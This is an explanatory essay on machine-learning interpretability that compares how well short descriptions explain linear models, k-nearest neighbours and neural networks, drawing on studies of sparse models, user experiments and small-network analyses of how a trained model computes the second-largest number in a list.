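# Why a short description of an algorithm can make a huge model understandable

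## What does it mean to understand a model?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how people can understand the systems they build. Unlike in ordinary programming, nobody writes out the steps a machine-learning program follows to reach its answers. Instead, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure for fitting the program to them. The resulting program, called a model, then handles inputs outside those examples. Some models are easy to explain, but others, especially neural networks, give good answers for reasons that even their makers cannot state.

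Researchers disagree about what it would take to explain a model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, still found no universally accepted definitions. The unsettled questions listed in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include what qualifies as an explanation and whether explanations have to be unique.

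Some models store enormous amounts of data but still seem easy to understand, because a single sentence can explain how they work. Neural networks can also be described briefly, but those descriptions barely help readers understand them. Explaining the difference requires some terms, which we can introduce with a very small model.

### A model with two parameters

Suppose someone wants to predict the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area, and has records of three flats: 20 square metres at 500 euros, 40 at 830 and 60 at 1,100. A linear model computes

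rent = w × area + b

The numbers w and b are the model's parameters, which it stores and uses to compute its outputs. Training means finding values for them. The usual method here, least squares, picks the pair that gives the smallest sum of squared errors on the known flats. For these three flats, that pair is w = 15 and b = 210, and the line misses the true rents by 10, 20 and 10 euros. After training, the model can predict the rent of a new flat. For one of 50 square metres, it returns 15 × 50 + 210 = 960 euros.

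A neural network is the same sort of object on another scale. It takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), multiplies them by stored parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the new list on to the next layer, which does the same again. The parameters may run into the billions. No formula gives their best values directly, so training starts from random ones and improves them in small steps:

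θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, and η sets the size of the step. Each step therefore moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same rule would also bring the rent model to 15 and 210 if the steps were small enough.

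### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton's paper is still the usual starting point for understanding what people mean when they call a model transparent. It distinguishes between transparency of the whole model, of its parts, and of its training procedure.

Simulatability applies to a model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. For the rent model, this takes seconds. Lipton distinguished two versions of the idea, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction, because the two can grow at very different rates. For example, a decision tree sorts inputs by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. A balanced tree with a million endpoints contains about a million questions, but any given input meets only about twenty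 of them, so a person could follow one prediction in a few minutes but would never read the whole tree.

Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but human patience and memory are limited enough that plausible values span only a few orders of magnitude. No family of models is therefore simulatable by nature. A linear model with very many inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be harder to work through than a compact neural network.

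Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the rent model, 15 is a price per square metre and 210 is a basic charge. Lipton warns against trusting such readings too far. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, adding the number of rooms to the rent model as a second input would probably change the 15, even though the flats are the same.

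Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For the rent model, the squared error plotted against w and b forms a bowl with a single lowest point, so we can prove in advance that training has one correct result. Deep learning (training networks with many layers) has no such general guarantee. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers did not understand how its optimisation methods work. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues are far more hopeful about the theory's future, but they still call present understanding "primitive".

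A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model whose inputs are elaborate hand-made combinations of measurements is algorithmically transparent but not decomposable. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three properties. People explain their decisions after making them, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

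### Working the algorithm on blank paper

Matthew Barnett, in the post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, objects that simulatability is the wrong standard. If a person can work through a model's decisions in reasonable time, that person can do whatever the model does, so no model that outperforms people could qualify as understandable. Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves in a game by trying many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. A strong program of this kind beats its human opponents, who cannot search as much in the time they have. Yet people who have read about the method in textbooks understand it.

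Barnett therefore distinguishes decision simulatability from theory simulatability. A model has decision simulatability if a human can step through its procedure and arrive at the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study the algorithm for a few hours, give up all the materials, and then operate it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes. Taking the materials away stops anyone from passing by copying out tables of weights. A student of tree search can rebuild the algorithm from memory, but Barnett argues that someone who has spent the same hours with a neural network's weights still has no idea why it decided as it did.

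The philosopher of science Henk de Regt similarly holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. This is almost the reverse of decision simulatability. A clerk who does a million multiplications without error has simulated the model but may not understand it at all, whereas a physicist can understand something by seeing roughly what will happen without calculating. De Regt also makes intelligibility depend on people's skills, which seems right for models too, since the blank-paper test gives different results for a statistician and a loan applicant.

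### The nearest-neighbour puzzle

The k-nearest neighbours method (k-NN) stores all its training examples and gives a new input the majority label among the k examples closest to it. Owen Shen's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (The Gradient, 2020) points out that k-NN fits poorly with the idea that understanding a model means holding it in one's head, because its parameters are in effect the entire dataset, which could be billions of points. Yet Shen considers the method interpretable in a sense, because anyone can say clearly what it does and even see why it made a particular choice. Shen could find no equally detailed description of neural networks. The best candidate was that a network learns a high-dimensional manifold (roughly, a curved surface in a space with very many dimensions) that maps onto the input data.

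Lipton's categories do not resolve the puzzle. k-NN with a billion stored examples is not simulatable, both because of its total size and because a plain version of the method measures the distance from the input to every example for each prediction. Barnett's test comes closer, because the procedure fits easily on the blank sheet, but its predictions can't be worked out without the data, which was taken away with the other materials. If the rules were relaxed to allow the dataset back, it would be fair to allow the neural network's weights back too, and a person could then do either computation by hand given enough time. The two cases would still feel different, so being able to carry out the computation cannot be the only advantage k-NN has over the network.

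### Three things a short description may describe

Part of the trouble with this comparison is that its two descriptions cover different things. "It reports the labels of the points closest to the input" describes how k-NN produces an answer. Shen contrasts it with a summary that would cover most models, "it finds parameters which satisfy certain constraints", which describes training. Shen rightly dismisses that summary as too broad to act on, but a fair comparison would use a description of how a network produces an answer. That description is about as short as the one for k-NN: multiply by the stored numbers, add up, apply a simple function, and repeat.

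In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program carries out, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on a particular run. Creel adds in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. To explain why a short description can make a huge model understandable, it also helps to distinguish three things the description could be about.

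The *prediction rule* is the procedure that computes an output from an input and the model's stored contents. The *training recipe* is the data source, architecture (the layout of the model's calculations), loss function and update rule that produce the model. The *learned algorithm* is the method, which nobody wrote down in advance, that a trained network uses to solve its task.

| | Rent model | k-nearest neighbours | Neural network that labels photographs |
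|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Find the line with the least squared error on three flats | Store the labelled examples | Start from random parameters and adjust them step by step to reduce the loss on labelled photographs |
| Prediction rule | Multiply the area by w and add b | Take the majority label of the k closest examples | Multiply, add, apply a simple function, repeat for each layer |
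| Learned algorithm | 15 euros per square metre on top of 210 | Nothing beyond the rule and the examples | Mostly unknown |

The people who build a network know its training recipe and prediction rule, but they may still not know the algorithm it has learned. Simon and colleagues insist that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory. Creel describes a similar position in genetic programming, where random variation and selection write the code. One can know the class to which the final algorithm belongs without knowing the algorithm itself. Knowing a network's prediction rule likewise means knowing only the class, because a network that labels photographs and one of the same design that grades X-rays share that rule and differ only in their stored numbers.

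The search for learned algorithms is called mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Following the researcher Chris Olah, they compare this to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. The comparison assumes that there is something like source code to recover. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) denies this for networks that handle language. It argues that such networks owe their abilities to the ambiguity of natural language, meaning its lack of exact rules, and that looking for rules in them misunderstands what kind of thing they are, although interpretation may still be useful as a stopgap. This may turn out to be true of much of what a large network does, but it is hard to accept in advance, because people can investigate whether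 a given network follows a method that can be stated on a given task.

### Four questions for any description

How clear a description feels is a poor guide to how good it is. Shen cites an experiment by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal on five interpretability techniques, in which the explanations that participants rated most highly did little to help them predict what the model would do. A better measure is how well a person can use the description to explain why the model produced a particular output, identify what would change that output, and predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input and where it will fail.

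This set of questions is a working choice, not an established standard, but similar questions appear elsewhere. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing on a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, lists what users want to ask of an AI system, including why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and when it fails. In philosophy, James Woodward requires a causal explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. This requirement rules out irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills do not explain why, since he would not have got pregnant without them. Woodward also asks over what range of changes a generalisation holds. Hooke's law, by which the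 pull of a spring is proportional to its extension, fails when the spring is stretched too far, and a person who knows the law but not its range cannot tell when it will fail.

The rent model is easy to understand. Its estimate of 960 euros for a flat of 50 square metres consists of 750 euros for floor area and a basic charge of 210 euros. Ten more square metres would add 150 euros, and a fresh coat of paint would add nothing, because the model has no input for paint. It would return 7,710 euros for a warehouse of 500 square metres, even if that figure is unrealistic. It will fail wherever rent depends on something other than area. For example, it gives the same figure for a flat by the station and a flat of the same size beside the sewage works.

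That last answer requires knowledge of flats as well as of the model, and the failure question often requires such outside knowledge. Lipton retells a case, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed such treatment would have taken it away from the patients it had kept alive. Nobody could find that danger from the parameters alone, without knowing something about where the data came from, which is part of the training recipe.

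For a neural network, the prediction rule does badly on all four counts. Its only explanation for labelling a photograph "basketball" is that "basketball" had the highest score after all the multiplying and adding. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a hypothetical image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs, so it might learn to call every orange object a basketball. It would still score well on pictures kept back from training if they came from the same collection. Its prediction rule would be the usual one, which contains nothing about colour. But "it calls orange things basketballs" is an equally short description of the learned algorithm, and a person who has it can answer every question on the list: the object was orange, blue paint would change the label, pumpkins will be labelled basketballs, and so will oranges.

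## Does having few parameters make a model understandable?

The two-parameter rent model is easy to understand, but a neural network with billions of parameters is not. The obvious explanation is size, and there are serious arguments for it.

### Rudin's case for small models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants courts and hospitals to use models that people can read directly. The usual alternative is to explain an opaque model with a second, simpler model that approximates it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so nobody can rely on it in a particular case.

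When the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age, Rudin often measures interpretability by sparsity, which means using few variables or rules. The reason is psychological. People can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two, and a model within that limit lets them see how all its parts work together. Rudin's main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

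- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

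Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. At λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that requires more than 130 factors.

The list does well on the four questions. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record because of his age and sex, and at 21 the prediction would change. It plainly ignores the seriousness of the current offence, so a judge knows to consider that separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Long forms also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, Rudin points out, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.)

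Small models can be as accurate as larger ones, at least on data of this kind. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and the best predictors were sparse.

Still, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because of its size. Its 130 factors are a nuisance, but Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. Rudin also says that interpretability can never have a single definition, and that sparsity is useful in some fields and not in others.

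### Do people understand shorter rules better?

Shorter rules save people time. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students on a machine-learning course made predictions by following sets of rules. They needed less than half as much time with rule sets from a method designed to produce small ones as with those from two older methods. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites other studies in which rule size affected people's speed, accuracy and confidence.

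A longer model can be just as usable as a shorter one. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports a study in which people answered questions about a model of diabetes risk, shown either as a decision tree or as a much smaller list of rules. People answered at least as accurately with the tree. This may be because a reader follows only one path through a tree, so, as Lipton observed, the number of steps matters more than the tree's total size.

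People don't reliably prefer short rules either. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules from four domains. They found no preference for shorter rules, and in two domains people preferred longer ones. The study measured plausibility, meaning how readily people accept a rule as an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish this from comprehensibility, which depends on how few mistakes a person makes when applying the model to new cases. For example, a model that always gives the most common answer is perfectly comprehensible but rarely plausible. So the preference for longer rules doesn't show that they are easier to use.

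### Pricing apartments with a transparent model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using a model much like the one in the rent example. In four experiments, 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first three, some participants had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, the numbers that multiply each input, and others saw only its predictions. The two-input model's coefficients were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The two models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the models.

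The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each apartment, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's output, and those who saw all eight were the worst, behind even the people who saw none. Eight coefficients were apparently too many, although they are within Rudin's limit of seven plus or minus two.

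Being able to anticipate the small model's predictions did not help people use them. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. Yet those who saw the small model's two coefficients followed the predictions no more closely than those who were given the eight-input model as a black box.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it doesn't account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, and got the same result.

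In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the model's coefficients did no harm. The researchers suspected that people who began by looking at the apartment itself noticed its odd layout, whereas the display of coefficients had distracted the earlier participants. They tested this on another 800 people and warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were.

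The harm therefore seems to come more from divided attention than from misunderstanding the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of model on one task with laypeople, and that experts might behave differently. No outside team seems to have repeated the test with the unusual apartments. In the nearest later study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Those who saw graphs of how each of six inputs affected the model's prediction were slightly more willing to rely on the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not test whether the graphs helped people catch particular mistakes.

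People can also misunderstand a model because it looks simple. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that participants did not understand a model well even when they saw its complete structure, and that they were more likely to misinterpret explanations of models that seemed easy.

### A network with ten parameters

In all these studies the inputs had familiar names, so a reader could use some knowledge of bathrooms or bicycles to interpret the model. The parameters inside a neural network have no such names, even when there are very few.

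In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest.

These networks read one number at a time and keep a few running values, called hidden neurons. At each step, a neuron's new value is a weighted sum of the new number and all the neurons' previous values, or zero if that sum is negative. After the last number, each position in the list gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' final values, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d neurons that reads a list of n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters.

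The smallest network ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC also built an ideal version by hand. If its neurons are A and B, both starting at zero, and x is the number it is reading, the updates are

new A = −A + B + x

new B = A − B − x

with negative results replaced by zero. Suppose the list is 3, 5. After the first number, A is 3 and B is 0. After the second, A is −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and B would be −2, so it becomes 0. The first position's score is A − B = 2 and the second's is B − A = −2, so the network correctly picks the first number. For any pair, A − B comes out as the second number minus the first. The whole algorithm is to subtract one number from the other and check the sign.

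The trained network is a slightly inaccurate version of this. Once its neurons are rescaled, its parameters have the same signs as the ideal ones, but their sizes differ slightly. It gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries.

### Deriving the error rate

One would ordinarily find that error rate by running the network on tens of thousands of random inputs and counting the mistakes. ARC wants to deduce it from the parameters instead, and calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Such estimates can be very crude. For a network that chooses among ten positions, one could estimate the accuracy at 10% without looking at any parameters.

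For the ten-parameter network, ARC could do much better. Each pair of inputs is a point on a plane, and the network divides the plane into six wedge-shaped regions that meet at the origin. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is simply

a₀ × first number − a₁ × second number

for some positive a₀ and a₁. Four of the regions lie well away from the line where the two numbers are equal, so the network answers correctly there as long as the right one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two regions contain that line, and there the two coefficients need to be almost exactly equal. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048.

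This small mismatch tilts the boundary between the network's two answers slightly away from the line where the two numbers are equal. The network is wrong only in the two slivers between the boundary and that line, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws its test inputs from a bell curve, so every direction on the plane is equally likely. The error rate should therefore be the slivers' share of a full circle, which is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. The rate ARC measured is very close to this.

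### Counting surprise

ARC judges mechanistic estimates in two ways. The first is whether an estimate is as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The second is surprise accounting, which *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) sets out. This method measures surprise in bits. A coin landing heads is one bit of surprise, and ten heads in a row is ten bits. Someone with no explanation of the ten-parameter network would expect it to be right half the time, so each correct answer would add one bit of surprise. A good explanation replaces this growing total with a small, fixed one.

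The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains about the accuracy once those facts are known. The second part is close to zero here because the calculation is nearly exact. The first part adds up as follows.

| Step in the explanation | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons, which changes nothing the network does | 0 |
| Check the signs of ten parameters and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
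| Work out the six regions that follow from this | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four of the regions | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients match to one part in 2,048 (11 bits) in the other two | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. If only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the parameters would perform as well, training did 40 bits of selection. An explanation with a larger total treats some consequences of training as coincidences. ARC thinks 40 bits is about right for the small network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

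A written explanation can be longer than the 40 bits, because steps that would be the same for any network of this design add no bits, however long they take to explain. The total also depends on which facts one treats as coin flips, and there is no settled rule for choosing them.

### From 10 parameters to 432

Checking every region works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC had to use approximate symmetries among the network's parameters to limit the number of checks, and claims only to more or less understand the result.

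The network with 16 neurons reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out approximately what five of its neurons do. Two of them together track the largest number so far, and a third holds the gap between that maximum and the latest number. The other two compute the maximum with one particular recent number left out, then subtract the latest number. Leaving numbers out is a sensible way to find the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out the 3 or the 7 keeps it at 9.

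Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC could not match them to any such plan. It also could not say how much the approximations in its account matter. It published the network as a challenge to find a method that estimates the accuracy from the parameters as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Readers on the forum LessWrong took up the challenge. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, but had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position. Another, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any part of the network badly reduced its accuracy, but that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised it to 100%, which suggests that the smaller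 numbers interfere and cause the mistakes. Keane later described the neurons' values as moving along a spiral, with the angle encoding a position in the list. These findings begin to explain when the network fails. But in those comments neither reader had derived the network's accuracy from its parameters, and no solution to the challenge seems to have appeared since.

### What a small size is good for

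A network with only a few hundred parameters is therefore not guaranteed to be understandable. ARC's standard is strict, and someone could know a lot about how a network works without meeting it. But even the looser account needed to answer the four questions has taken considerable effort and is still incomplete.

A model also doesn't have to be small to be understandable. ARC built a network by hand that finds the second-largest of ten numbers by leaving each one out in turn, and it is 99% accurate. It has 22 neurons, so the same formula gives 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 parameters, compared with 432 in the trained network. Its method is still easy to state, because people chose the method first and the parameters afterwards.

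A larger network's behaviour can also be easier to estimate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes estimates that outperform sampling for wide networks with random, untrained parameters. All of such a network's parameters come from one known distribution, however many there are, and the method uses that distribution instead of the individual values. Training gives the parameters structure, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks. One idea in the post is to find a more structured distribution from which a trained network's parameters might have been drawn, which would amount to a compressed description of them.

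A small size does limit how much there is to explain. Training cannot put more bits of selection into a network than its parameters can hold. At 32 bits each, 432 parameters hold 13,824 bits, so a full explanation in ARC's sense must be shorter than that, though knowing the limit doesn't help find one. When the inputs have clear meanings, a small model is also quicker to apply by hand, with fewer chances for a typing error.

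Having few parameters also makes a model's faults easier to find for someone who is looking for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's coefficients to invent their oddest apartment, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 350 square feet. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so this apartment's bathrooms add three times as much to the predicted price as its floor area does. Many of the participants saw the same two coefficients, but they were pricing apartments rather than looking for faults.

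## Why does nearest neighbours seem clear however much data it stores?

Nobody has fully explained ARC's network of 432 parameters. Yet people who hear a one-sentence description of k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) tend to feel that they understand it, even if it stores a billion numbers. An example with four stored points is enough to show what a reader learns from that description. The gaps in the description appear only with more data and more dimensions.

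### Four points and a query

k-NN stores n examples, each made up of a list of m numbers and a label. It also needs a way to measure how far apart two lists are. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to any number of dimensions:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a_m − b_m)²]

The algorithm then gives a new input, or query, the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. With two labels, people usually choose an odd k to avoid ties.

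Suppose k is 3, the query is the point (2, 2), and the method has stored four points.

| Stored point | Label | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | red | 1 |
| (2, 4) | blue | 2 |
| (4, 3) | red | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| (5, 6) | blue | 5 |

The three closest points are red, blue and red, so the answer is red by two votes to one. If someone deletes (1, 2), the point (5, 6) becomes the third closest and the answer changes to blue. Deleting (4, 3) has the same effect, but deleting either blue point leaves the answer red. We can see all of this from the order of the table, without any new calculation.

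The effect of moving the query is a little harder to work out. With four points and three votes, only the farthest point is left out, so the answer is red whenever that point is blue. When the query is at (2, 2), the farthest point is (5, 6). Every point on the line where the two coordinates add up to 7 is equally far from (1, 2) and (5, 6), so (5, 6) stops being the farthest once the query crosses that line. The shortest route from (2, 2) to the line ends at (3.5, 3.5). Just beyond it the answer is blue, even though the closest stored point, (4, 3), is red.

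### From four points to a billion numbers

Suppose the method stores a million photographs, each a list of 1,000 brightness values. That makes a billion numbers, or four gigabytes at 32 bits each. The instructions are still the same few lines. A prediction now requires a million distances, each with a thousand subtractions, but with k = 3 the explanation of any one answer is still three labelled examples.

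The description of k-NN can be short because nearly all the information it uses to make predictions is in the stored data, just as nearly all the information a neural network uses is in its weights. But a person can usually understand k-NN's stored examples by looking at them, which is much harder to do with weights.

The examples behind a k-NN model's prediction each mean something on their own. Stanford HAI's *What is a k-Nearest Neighbors (k-NN)?* explains the method with fruit. To tell an apple from an orange, the model finds the stored fruits most similar in size, colour and weight, and checks their labels. A reader who knows fruit can inspect each of these examples and notice, for instance, an orange labelled as an apple, but can't check a single weight in a neural network this way.

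Nearest neighbours seems clear largely because people can recognise the examples it stores. If we shuffle the 1,000 pixels of every stored photograph and every query in the same way, the distance formula adds up the same squared differences in a different order, so every distance and prediction stays the same. The model is as large as before and follows the same rule, but its neighbours now look like television static, and saying that a query resembles three patches of static explains very little.

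Nearest neighbours also seems clear because so few examples vote. In a typical neural network, a large share of the weights contributes to every output, whereas a k-NN answer comes from k examples that a person can view side by side. The other 999,997 photographs matter too, since any of them would have voted if it had been closer, and a person has to trust the computer that none was. But checking that three pictures look right is far easier than checking a billion multiplications. This advantage disappears if k is 1,001, or in kernel machines, a smooth relative of k-NN in which every stored example may get a weighted vote.

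However, which examples are "closest" depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose a k-NN model stores flats by floor area in square metres and distance from the station in kilometres. The query is a flat of 50 square metres, 0.4 kilometres from the station. Flat A is 52 square metres and 2.4 kilometres away, while flat B is 60 square metres and 0.5 kilometres away. By Euclidean distance, A is closer to the query, at about 2.8 against 10 for B. If the model stores distance from the station in metres instead, A is about 2,000 from the query and B only about 100, so B is closer. The one-sentence description of k-NN is equally true of both models, so it is informative only if the reader also knows the measure of similarity. That is harder to know when the distances are between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents its inputs.

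Finally, k-NN learns by storing its data, so its training recipe and its prediction rule are close to a single instruction, and there is no separate learned algorithm to discover. The effect of deleting (1, 2) was therefore easy to find, because removing a stored point gives exactly the model that training without it would have produced. With a neural network, you would generally have to retrain to be sure of the effect. In practice, people do tune k, the choice of inputs and their scales, often by trying several versions on examples they have set aside, so k-NN also involves a little learning in the ordinary sense. But this usually adds only a handful of settings, which are easy to write down.

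### What theory guarantees

Knowing how a method works doesn't tell anyone whether it works well. For k-NN, the mathematicians Thomas Cover and Peter Hart gave a partial answer in 1967. It compares the method with the best rule that anyone could possibly use, which still makes mistakes if identical inputs can have different labels. The error rate of that ideal rule is the Bayes error, R*. For two labels and k = 1, Cover and Hart showed that as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the expected error of k-NN approaches a value no greater than

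2R*(1 − R*)

If the ideal rule is wrong 5% of the time, the nearest-neighbour rule will therefore end up wrong at most 9.5% of the time.

With enough examples, the nearest neighbour is so close to the query that its label has almost the same odds as the query's. Suppose 90% of the inputs at some spot are red. The ideal rule always answers red there and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of one stored example, so it is wrong whenever that label differs from the query's true label. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Averaging over all spots gives the bound.

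Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor classification* sets out the conditions for this argument. The stored examples must be independent draws from the same source as the queries. The odds of each label must also change continuously from one input to the next, except at inputs common enough to recur exactly. If k grows with the data but remains a vanishing fraction of it, the error falls to R*. For inputs that are ordinary lists of numbers, work beginning with Charles Stone's removed the continuity condition.

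These results don't apply directly to a model with limited data, so Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also derived bounds for any number of examples, n. The k nearest neighbours of a query usually fill a region that contains about k/n of all inputs, and chance shifts the average of their labels by about 1/√k. A larger k therefore makes the vote less noisy but includes examples farther from the query. Outside a band around the boundary between the two labels, k-NN very probably agrees with the ideal rule. This lets us partly predict where the model will fail from the k-NN rule alone.

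The bounds also show how the amount of data needed grows with the number of dimensions, d. Suppose the odds of a label change at most in proportion to distance, and few inputs lie close to the boundary. Under one standard version of these assumptions, the gap between k-NN's error and R* shrinks like n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the gap then takes 4 times as much data in 2 dimensions, about 1,000 times as much in 18, and about a quadrillion times as much in 98. No other method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions, so other methods share this problem.

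### When everything is about equally far away

Many dimensions also threaten the idea of a neighbour itself. A squared distance is a sum of m contributions, one for each coordinate. If the contributions are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives these approximations:

average distance ≈ √(mμ)

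spread of the distances ≈ σ / (2√μ)

The average distance between two random points grows as √m, where m is the number of dimensions, but the spread of those distances does not grow, so it shrinks as 1/√m relative to the average. If each coordinate is a random number between 0 and 1, the spread is about 0.24 in any number of dimensions.

*Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example of 10,000 such points in 50 dimensions. The average distance between two points is 2.87, and a query's nearest neighbour is typically 1.97 away, so the best match is only about a third closer than a point picked at random. By a rough calculation from the formulas above, in 1,000 dimensions the average distance would be 12.9 and the nearest of 10,000 points would be about 12 away, only 7% closer.

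Kevin Beyer and colleagues turned this into a definition in 1999, and *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) starts from it. A nearest-neighbour search is unstable if, as dimensions are added, the farthest stored point almost certainly ends up less than 1% farther away than the nearest, and the same is true for any smaller percentage. Beyer's team proved that a search is unstable whenever the variance of the distances, divided by the square of their average, goes to zero. Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán later showed that the search is stable if this ratio does not go to zero, at least with enough stored points.

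Lopez Fune ran simulations with 500 random points in up to 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, small disturbances changed the nearest neighbour more often. A few points also became "hubs", which appeared in the neighbour lists of many unrelated queries. Neighbours would be poor explanations if the same few examples were cited for every query.

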